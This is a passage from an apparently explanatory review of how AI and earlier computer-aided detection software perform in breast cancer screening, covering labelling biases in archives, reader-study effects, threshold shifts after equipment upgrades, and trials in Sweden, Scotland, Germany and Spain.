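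The Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Radiologists went back to the 1,345 women whom only the software had flagged and found 11 cancers. In an archive, these would have counted as false alarms unless they were diagnosed later. Relabelling 11 women out of more than 10,000 would hardly change the software's specificity, but those cancers raised the number detected by 10.4%. The check was incomplete, because 1,290 of the flagged women had no tests beyond a second look at their images.

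Overdiagnosis widens the gap in measured accuracy between radiologists and software. If radiologists recall a woman with a harmless cancer, a biopsy confirms it and the recall counts as a detection. If only the software flags her, she may never receive a diagnosis, and the flag counts as a false alarm. This understates the software's accuracy, but acting on the flag would not have helped her, because she was better off without the diagnosis.

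Other labelling errors make the software look more accurate than it is. As in the Bergen series, the software can flag the right woman but mark the wrong place, and a study that ignores location still counts the cancer as found. In the evaluation of Google's system, the software marked the precise location in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. If a correct location is required, its detection rate for interval cancers falls from 25% to roughly 15%.

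The way a study selects women without cancer can also bias the comparison against radiologists. In *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*, radiologists had recalled 57% of the women whose biopsies found no cancer, while the software would have flagged 15%. The article suggests studying whether AI could reduce unnecessary biopsies. But many of these women were in the group because a radiologist had recalled them. Women whom only the software would have sent for a biopsy never had one, so the group excluded them. The comparison would therefore favour the software even if it caused as many unnecessary biopsies as radiologists did.

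Finally, the software and the radiologists may miss the same cancers, particularly if the software was trained on cancers that radiologists had found. If follow-up does not reveal a cancer that both missed, the study does not count it, which makes both look more sensitive. Kohn and colleagues describe the general rule that an imperfect reference standard makes a test look better if the test and the standard tend to make the same mistakes, and worse if their mistakes are independent.

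### Radiologists behave differently in an experiment

Radiologists may judge the same mammogram differently depending on how common cancer is among the mammograms they are reading, while AI software gives it the same score regardless. Radiologists in reader studies also know they are in an experiment. They may therefore perform differently than they do in the clinic, so a reader study may not show how the software compares with radiologists in practice.

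Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both sets contained more cancers than usual. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their clinical results varied less from one radiologist to another. If this is typical, reader studies compare AI with radiologists performing below their usual standard, which makes the software look better than it is.

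Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the opposite problem. Over nine months, they added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case as artificial. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

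The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists could evidently see most of these cancers when they expected to find them.

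Psychologists see the same pattern in people searching for objects on a screen. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10% and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

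The hospital experiment could not isolate the effect of prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. Their argument is reasonable, but time pressure and interruptions in a clinic could also cause misses. A fair test of prevalence alone is impractical because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with realistic prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

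*Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found closer agreement between the laboratory and the clinic. Ten Australian readers reread 200 examinations that they had reported in the clinic. When they could see the women's previous mammograms, their decisions matched their clinical ones almost as well as two laboratory readings of the same images matched each other. Where performance differed, it tended to be better in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the reverse because their readers had extra help in the clinic, such as computer-aided detection in the study by Gur and colleagues.

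The apparent improvement may come partly from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although five of the ten sets had fewer missed cancers than planned. Readers are inconsistent, so on a second reading they would be expected to find some of the cancers they had missed and miss some they had found. In a set with ten of each, the reader's clinical score is 50% by design, probably well below the reader's sensitivity in ordinary work. That score would tend to rise on a second reading even if the laboratory had no effect.

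These studies do not settle whether radiologists perform better or worse in the laboratory than in the clinic. The experiment by Evans and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on missed cancers because radiologists took the inserted cases for real patients, but it involved only 50 cancers at one hospital. If its result holds generally, reader studies underestimate how much AI could help in a clinic, where readers who are tired or not expecting cancer miss cancers they are able to recognise.

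### When the mammography machine changes

An archive contains images from particular machines at a particular time. Researchers in Aberdeen saw how much this matters when they ran Mia, a commercial AI system, on 55,916 archived screens. The screens came from five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's maker had not previously evaluated it on that model.

At the threshold that the company had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia was still very good at ranking the women by their likelihood of cancer, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was wrong for these images. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it could not reveal this problem.

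The company then set a new threshold using a sample of the Aberdeen images. Mia's recall rate still jumped on four of the machines, on dates that differed between machines. The researchers traced each jump to an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it. Nobody had changed Mia, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the first radiologist's accuracy.

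Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0% when each version had its own threshold. It then flagged 91.4% of the screen-detected cancers. The first radiologist flagged 86.1%, with a recall rate of 5.4%.

Sharma et al. (2023), the company's own study of 275,900 past examinations described earlier, concluded that its AI had potential as an independent reader across "different screening programmes, mammography equipment and geographies". The Aberdeen result is compatible with that conclusion, but it shows that a system with this potential can still be unusable on the first day at a new site.

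Google's system had a higher recall rate on the same model of machine, the Selenia Dimensions. In the British archive, it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. Researchers also ran the system alongside routine care at two London screening services, without letting its results affect care. With thresholds based on images from about 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologists to read the images recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

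Older images dominate some of the collections that developers can use. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 studies in which a single software configuration of the older Hologic model accounts for 45.8%, while the two versions involved in the Aberdeen upgrade account for 1.8% and 2.5%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covers 498 machines, including most of those in the British screening programme, reports that image-processing versions, settings and X-ray doses vary between machines. The audit shows how common the conditions for a shift are, but not how often a shift occurs, because it did not measure how these differences affect AI.

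A local service may not have enough cancers to reset a threshold well. The company used 200 confirmed cancers for the first Aberdeen adjustment. At the service's rate of about 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding 200 takes about 25,000 screens. An upgrade to the machines then makes some of that work obsolete. Aberdeen had too few cancers from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more. For their later live study, de Vries and colleagues paused changes to the machines and kept the old thresholds because they had no time to recalibrate.

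A service can instead adjust the threshold until the software recalls an acceptable share of women, as the London researchers did. This takes weeks and requires no cancer outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the software still finds the same cancers. The risk is greatest when an equipment change lowers the scores, because the resulting fall in recalls may look like an improvement until the missed cancers cause symptoms. A rise in scores is easier to notice because it quickly produces many extra recalls.

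Larsen and colleagues note that companies regularly update their commercial AI models, so a hospital may be using a different version from the one researchers tested.

### The same results can have opposite explanations

In retrospective research, AI has been more accurate than radiologists in reader studies but only as accurate as their past decisions in archives. One possible explanation is that radiologists perform worse in the laboratory than in practice, as they did in the study by Gur and colleagues. Reader studies would then overstate AI's advantage, and the archive results would be more accurate. Another is that archives count only the cancers that were eventually diagnosed, which favours the radiologists because they found most of them. In that case, AI's advantage would be real but would not show up in the archive results.

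Testing more software on more old mammograms cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because both predict the same results. Researchers would need to know how many of the women flagged only by the software had cancer on the day they were screened.

Knowing the direction of an error can still help, as Kohn and colleagues argue. If incomplete follow-up puts the software at a disadvantage and it still matches the radiologists, the result is more impressive than it looks. But this reasoning holds only if the other errors are small or are in the same direction. A system that benefits from loose rules about location may also lose credit for cancers that nobody confirmed, and the archive does not contain enough information to tell which effect is larger.

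Researchers can correct some of the errors by recalculating the PPV for a realistic cancer rate, reweighting the mix of cancers and setting thresholds on recent local images. But they cannot calculate the results of tests that women never had, or what radiologists would have decided if they had seen the software's marks, including any wrong marks they would have accepted. They can learn this only by having radiologists use the software on current patients and following up the women it flags.

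## Early computer-aided detection: approved on reader studies, then observed in practice

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software on current patients, on a very large scale, years before deep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998.

Mammograms were then on film, so the ImageChecker scanned the film with a laser, analysed the digital image and marked suspicious areas. The radiologist first read the film as usual, then switched on the markers and rechecked the marked areas for anything missed (FDA, 1998). Because the markers were used only to look for missed findings, the software could add recalls but not prevent them.

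Nearly all CAD marks were false. In a Swedish review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) put the average at two false marks per examination and 400 for each true one. Most of the true marks were on cancers that the radiologist would have seen anyway, so there were even more false marks for each useful one. Even if CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, as optimists estimated, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

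### The evidence for approval

FDA said the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The figures came from the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. An FDA medical officer gave the agency's advisers a higher estimate, saying the device could pick out 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The efficacy claim for a later version was also higher, at 30,500 additional early detections for every 100,000 cancers that screening found. beudamed's *P970058 S012* records that in 2002 FDA approved a more cautious wording, "up to 23.4%" of cancers in women who had a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier.

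The approval file for a rival product, MammoReader, reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, shows how researchers arrived at such numbers. The company collected 327 cancers in women whose previous mammogram had been read as negative. Three radiologists, who could see the later mammogram showing the cancer, judged whether the same lesion was visible on the earlier one and deserved a recall. By a weighted count of their votes, 109 of the 327 cancers met both conditions, and the software had marked 75 of those. The company therefore estimated that MammoReader could help find 23% of the cancers an average of 14 months earlier.

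This estimate assumes that a radiologist who does not know where the cancer will appear would act on the right mark and dismiss the others. MammoReader put an average of 3.3 false marks on each normal examination. In a study in the same file, ten radiologists read 300 screening examinations and recalled 18.1% with the software and 15.1% without it. FDA approved the product in January 2002 with evidence that it increased recalls but no evidence that radiologists using it found more cancers among their own patients.

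Reader studies pointed to the same trade-off. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which were mammograms taken before an interval cancer. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. In this test set, that is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected. If only two in every 1,000 screened women have such a cancer, the same changes produce about 350.

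British experiments were less encouraging. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005) did not make a case for using CAD in the national programme and warned that prompts might have effects in routine use that an experiment could not detect.

### How payment spread the software

In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress had by then required Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, to pay for it, and the payment rose in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures and puts the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Medicare was paying about $7 per examination,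 and many private insurers were paying more than $20.

Clinics were therefore paid to use computer-aided detection before anyone had measured its effect on ordinary patients at scale. The payments also made a later trial harder to run, since few clinics would want to give up a tool that brought in money and that most of their competitors had.

### Two American studies of routine practice

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. They used registry data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker in that period, so the team could compare their results before and after adoption, and with those of the 36 facilities that never adopted it.

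Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when many facilities had replaced film with digital mammograms. They compared 495,818 digital examinations read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Both studies counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
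| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In Fenton's study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance because only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer. Assuming the increase was real, the team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that an editorial called the results surprising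 and disappointing.

Lehman and colleagues found that CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy in any group of women. They designed their study to address the possible objection that Fenton had studied radiologists who were still learning to use CAD and were reading film with early software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results. The only significant change in detection was an increase in DCIS.

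The most troubling result is that 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate, and the confidence interval barely excludes no effect.

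Fenton responded to the 2015 study with a commentary that The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) summarises. The title gives his recommendation.

### The British trial

CADET II tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two readers. An earlier CADET study had found that one reader with CAD could, but it used old mammograms. According to Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008), the researchers worried that readers without the pressure of a real clinic would flag more women "just in case". They therefore repeated the comparison on women attending screening in Manchester, Nottingham and Coventry.

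*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reported a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women had both, so the main comparison was between two readings of the same mammograms rather than between randomised groups. The two small groups had 12 and 8 cancers, far too few to compare.

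Among the women with both readings, 227 had a cancer that at least one method found. Double reading found 199 of these cancers, with a recall rate of 3.4%, and the single reader with CAD found 198, with a recall rate of 3.9%. Both methods found 170 of the cancers, while 29 were found only by double reading and 28 only by the single reader with CAD. *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (Yee) describes a follow-up analysis of these differences, which found that two readers were better at spotting distorted tissue and one reader with CAD was better at spotting areas denser than the matching part of the other breast.

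The near-tie is imprecise, since Azavedo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity that runs from about 7 percentage points worse with CAD to 7 points better. Both sensitivities are also too high because data on interval cancers were incomplete. Azavedo and colleagues rated the trial as the best available but judged the evidence insufficient to show that CAD could replace a reader.

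### Why CADET II looked better

The American studies compared a radiologist using CAD with a radiologist working without it. CADET II compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It had no group with one unaided reader, so it cannot show how much of the result was due to the software. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that double reading raises detection by 4% to 14% over single reading. If that applied here, one unaided reader would have found between 175 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between 7 and 23. This would be a real gain, but the estimate depends on a comparison from other studies.

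The British readers were also unusually experienced. All 27 had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year. In Fenton's study, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year accounted for about half of the mammograms read with CAD. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the British readers also had four days of training in the software, including two practising on old films.

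In the trial, the software also had a defined role. It replaced the second reader in a programme that already kept recalls low, whereas American clinics added it to a system that recalled one woman in ten. The trial used a later version of the ImageChecker than Fenton's facilities did, which probably helped as well. In an interview in HealthManagement (2011), the CADET II team reported one or two false marks per case, while Fenton and colleagues mention up to four marks on the average mammogram.

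Even so, the extra recalls turned a potential saving into a loss. Guerriero and colleagues calculated that, per 1,000 women, a large British screening unit would save £1,176 in reading time and spend £639 on equipment, maintenance and training. The half-percentage-point rise in recalls would cost another £764, leaving a net loss of £227. They did not include the cost of arbitration, which Gilbert told AuntMinnie should accompany CAD to keep recalls down.

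Some American results were also favorable. Gromet's review of 231,221 mammograms found that CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008). Azavedo and colleagues rated that study low quality because it was retrospective and its follow-up was unclear.

### What went wrong in America

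False marks are a likely explanation for Fenton's results, because recalls rise quickly if a radiologist acts on even a few of several thousand false marks. But they do not explain Lehman's results, in which CAD did not increase recalls.

Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks. When 400 marks are false for each true one, dismissing nearly all of them is correct, but a reader in that habit will also dismiss some true ones. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms which concluded that CAD marks did not influence radiologists' decisions overall. Ignoring the marks would explain why the false alarms and the apparent gain in sensitivity both disappeared between the two studies.

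Ignoring the marks cannot make a radiologist worse, however, so it does not explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists. Trusting the software too much could explain it, because a reader who treats unmarked areas as safe will miss the cancers that CAD misses. According to Azavedo and colleagues, CAD marked 98% to 99% of cancers that appeared as tiny calcium deposits, but between 50% and 89% of the others. Only 15% to 20% of cancers found at screening appear as such deposits. In an experiment by Taplin and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if it lacked calcium and CAD had left it unmarked. CAD's high sensitivity to calcium deposits may also explain the extra DCIS in both American studies, since DCIS often appears as such deposits.

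Weak study designs are another possible explanation. Nobody assigned CAD at random, and Lehman and colleagues concede that radiologists may have used it for harder mammograms, which could hide a benefit. This is a less convincing explanation for Fenton's rise in recalls, because the patients at the seven facilities hardly changed. These facilities recalled fewer women than the other 36 before they adopted CAD, and more afterwards.

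The observational data rule out the biggest claims for CAD, unless the bias was large. Optimists thought CAD would raise detection by 20%, but the confidence interval in Lehman's study extends only to an increase of about 15%. A modest benefit remains possible. Some of the optimism came from studies in which a radiologist recorded a decision, looked at the CAD marks and then recorded another decision. In these studies, every cancer found on the second look counted as a benefit of CAD, including any that the radiologist would have found on the first look if they had not expected help.

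### Does the same apply to deep learning?

The problem of false marks is much smaller now. In the Norwegian data on Transpara 2.1, about one in 16 examinations with the top score came from a woman with a screen-detected or interval cancer. This figure counts examinations rather than marks, but it differs enough from 400 to one that a radiologist has good reason to take a high score seriously. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The bias towards DCIS also does not seem to have carried over in the same form. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones.

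So the Fenton and Lehman studies are not evidence that today's software does not work. But MASAI, like CADET II, compared AI support with double reading by experienced European readers, so it does not show what the software does for an American radiologist working alone. CAD failed in that setting, and the PRISM trial will test AI there.

Readers can still ignore a correct mark or trust a wrong one, and better software may make over-trust more likely because it is right more often. Later experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Some current products also show their marks during the first reading, whereas the ImageChecker's instructions required the radiologist to form an unaided opinion first. Weak study design also remains a concern, since much of the evidence from current deployments is observational.

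The approval rules have changed less than the software. FDA moved these products to a lower risk class in 2020. The regulation reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* requires companies to show that a product improves readers' performance. Companies can use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study as evidence, and they do not have to provide data on interval cancers or on recalls in routine use. The clinical evidence Innolitics lists for one deep-learning aid is a retrospective study of 14 radiologists and 240 cases.

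## Prospective paired studies: AI and radiologists reading the same women

CADET II compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms in live screening, and researchers have since tested deep-learning systems in much the same way. In a prospective paired study, radiologists and the software both read every woman's mammogram, and the service can recall her if either flags it. Further tests can then reveal cancers that only the software flagged, which researchers using archived mammograms would often have counted as false alarms.

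### What pairing can and cannot measure

In the earlier invented example, 80 of 10,000 women had a cancer that tests could find. Radiologists flagged 50 of these cancers, and the software flagged 60, including 18 that the radiologists missed. If the service tests every woman whom either flagged, it finds 68 cancers, and researchers can calculate that the software flagged 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 times as many as the radiologists. They can't calculate the true sensitivities, 75% and 62.5%, because they don't know about the other 12 cancers, but the ratio between them is also 1.2 because both are fractions of the same 80 cancers.

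The researchers still cannot calculate the sensitivity of either the AI or the radiologists. Dividing by the 68 known cancers would make the radiologists' sensitivity appear to be 74%.

Most flagged women have no further tests, because a consensus panel looks at the images first and dismisses most of the flags. If the panel wrongly dismisses a flag, the cancer stays hidden, as it would in a study of archived images. This matters less to a screening service deciding whether to use the software, since its panel would dismiss flags in routine use too.

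The effect of human double reading is harder to remove. Each radiologist in these European studies knows that a colleague is reading the same mammogram. To estimate what would happen without the colleague, researchers exclude the colleague's decisions and assume that the remaining radiologist's decisions would not have changed. But a radiologist who is the only human reader might search more carefully or rely on the software.

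Paired studies also cannot compare interval cancer rates, because every woman benefits from all the readers and the whole group therefore has a single rate.

### Replacing one of two radiologists

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest of these studies, ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital and reported it in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and Insight MMG, software from the South Korean company Lunit, independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her images, with the software's marks visible, and decided whether to recall her. The team then worked out what each combination of initial readers would have found.

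| First readers | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Two radiologists and one radiologist plus AI differed on 27 women with cancer. The software flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged eight that the first radiologist and the software missed. Both pairings found the other 242. One radiologist plus AI therefore found 4% more cancers, and because the pairings differed on so few, the estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 9%. If the same counts had come from two separate groups of 55,581 women, the interval would have been from about 12% fewer cancers to 24% more.

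The study's generous non-inferiority margin allowed a loss of 15%, or 37 of the 250 cancers. This was based on an earlier Swedish study, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had a sensitivity 15% lower than the most sensitive quarter. One radiologist plus AI would have been non-inferior without this allowance. For AI alone, the interval ran from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more. That is well within the margin, but a 7% loss would still worry a screening programme.

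Even under "AI alone", two radiologists discussed every woman whom the software flagged. They knew whether the human first readers had flagged her too, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more willing to dismiss flags that came only from the software. A service without human first readers would not have that information, so its recalls might not fall by the 47% reported for AI alone.

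Fredrik Strand, the senior author, told AuntMinnie it was "safe to say" that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The evidence that it can assist is strong, but the evidence for replacing reads depends on the assumption that radiologists would read the same way without a second human reader.

The software marked the right place in all 19 cancers that it alone flagged. This is much better than its competitor's result on the Bergen interval cancers, but the two results are not comparable, because a panel will usually dismiss a wrong mark if it sees nothing suspicious there, so cancers with wrong marks are rarely counted.

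### Adding a reader to the usual two

When the software is an extra reader, double reading continues as before, so researchers do not have to estimate what would have happened without one of the human readers. Three studies used this arrangement: ScreenTrustCAD, the Scottish GEMINI study by de Vries and colleagues, and a German study.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report results for 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the score from the software, Transpara 1.7. Every examination with the top score of 10 went to the consensus conference, along with those the radiologists had flagged. Adding the examinations scored 10 raised the number of cases at the conference from 1,403 to 2,264.

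| | Extra cancers | Extra recalls | Extra recalls per extra cancer | Recalls per cancer with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 19 (+8%) | 87 (+5%) | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Aberdeen | 11 (+10%) | 55 (+11%) | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 10 (+10%) | 149 (+22%) | 14.9 | 6.6 |

The gain in cancers detected was similar in all three places, despite three different products, but the number of extra recalls needed to achieve it varied. In Stockholm and Aberdeen, an extra recall was at least about as likely to reveal a cancer as an ordinary recall. In Germany it was less than half as likely, because the panel there recalled a much larger share of the women whom only the software had flagged.

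The additional review by senior readers, more than the software, may explain some of the extra cancers found in Aberdeen. Two or three senior readers reviewed each flagged case, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. Four of the 11 women with cancer had already been through arbitration, so a third radiologist had also decided not to recall them. De Vries and colleagues had no comparison group of women whose images the senior readers reviewed again without a flag.

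The second look is unlikely to explain everything, though. The reviewers found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women whom double reading had cleared but the software had flagged. That is close to the 9.7 per 1,000 that double reading found among all the women, so the software had picked out a group in which missed cancers were unusually common.

Lehnen and colleagues found that all nine invasive cancers flagged only by the software were luminal A-like, a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of them were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow fast and does not respond to hormone treatment. But among the 40 cancers that were not luminal A-like, the software flagged 35 and the average radiologist 36, so the data do not show that AI is bad at finding the more dangerous cancers. Its advantage was in the luminal A-like group,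 where it flagged 53 of 59 and the average radiologist 40.

The German team also calculated the effect of replacing one radiologist with the software instead of adding it to both. The unit would have found about 110 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Leaving most examinations unread

The Spanish trial, AITIC, gave the software more authority. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* describes two strategies run in parallel on the same 31,301 women in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara 1.7 scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists used AI support to read those scored from 8 to 10.

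The software classed 19,917 examinations as low risk. The AI strategy reduced the number of human readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy, raising the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%.

The trial's non-inferiority margin for recalls was a relative increase of 5%. The confidence interval in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* runs from 9.0% to 20.6%, so all of it lies beyond the margin. A trial can fail a non-inferiority test simply because it is too small to be sure, but this one showed that recalls rose by more than the team had decided in advance to accept. (The news report by Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, has this the wrong way round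 and gives the recall rate as non-inferior.)

The PPV of recall was 13.2% in both strategies, so each extra cancer detected came with about seven extra recalls, roughly the programme's usual rate. A programme that considers this rate acceptable might reasonably accept the increase in both recalls and cancers detected.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only the standard strategy found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in examinations that the software had classed as low risk and nobody in the AI strategy had read, or about one in every 1,800 unread examinations. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed as normal, so the AI strategy missed slightly more cancers in the examinations its radiologists read than in those they did not. The women came to no harm, because the standard strategy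 caught all 24 cancers. In a programme that had stopped reading low-risk examinations, the 11 unread examinations would have been reported as normal.

The results depended heavily on the type of image. Of the women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, the layered X-ray technique. With digital mammography, the AI strategy raised detection by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all the extra cancers and recalls in the trial came from this group. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same, while the reading workload fell by 65.5%. Nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in the tomosynthesis group.

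AI may have less to add to tomosynthesis because radiologists already see more with it, or the software may be weaker on these images. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. According to Allegretto, the team wants more research on AI with tomosynthesis and on the legal and safety questions of leaving examinations unread.

The radiologists who read without AI for the trial's standard strategy had until recently been reading with it. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same unit used AI to support double reading from March 2021 to March 2022, right up to the start of the trial. The standard strategy would look worse than it should if the radiologists had come to depend on the AI's marks, and better if they had learned from them.

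### A headline result that was partly simulated

GEMINI's main result combines the live extra read with a triage rule that de Vries and colleagues simulated afterwards. Under this rule, the software replaces the second radiologist when neither it nor the first radiologist flags a woman for recall. The combined pathway would find 10.4% more cancers, recall 0.8% fewer women and cut human readings by up to 31%.

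The near-zero change in recalls combines an observed increase with a simulated decrease. The live extra read raised recalls by 11.3%, bringing 55 more women back for tests. The simulated triage would have lowered recalls by 12.2% by removing second readers, who in fact read the mammograms and contributed to the recall decisions.

The 31% saving also depends on having only one person review each case that the software flags after double reading. During the study, two or three people reviewed each of these cases. The saving would be 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three.

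In the simulation, the triage rule lost none of the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. With so few cancers, a true loss of almost 3% could have produced the same result. The simulation also assumed that the first radiologist would read just as well with less work to do and no second radiologist reading after them. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and call for studies that put the best of the simulated pathways into practice.

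### Faults in live use

GEMINI is more informative than the other studies about what happens when a service connects AI software to its existing equipment. Between February and October 2023, 17,421 women attended screening, but the results cover only 10,889 of them.

Most of the gap comes from an error in an old IT system, which timed out a radiographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, the images of 4,992 women never reached the software. The software could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its approved use. A few women opted out or needed repeat images for technical reasons.

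The IT fault probably did not distort the comparison between AI and radiologists. Radiologists found cancer at almost the same rate in the women it affected (10.2 per 1,000) as in the others (10.3), and recalled similar shares of both groups. But the fault did reduce the benefit. The 11 extra cancers amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women whose images the software read, but only about 0.6 per 1,000 of all the women who should have had an AI reading. A service can repair an IT fault, but it would still have the unreadable examinations, which were about a tenth of those that reached the software.

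Every woman in the Stockholm study had an AI result, although Dembrower and colleagues had excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them.

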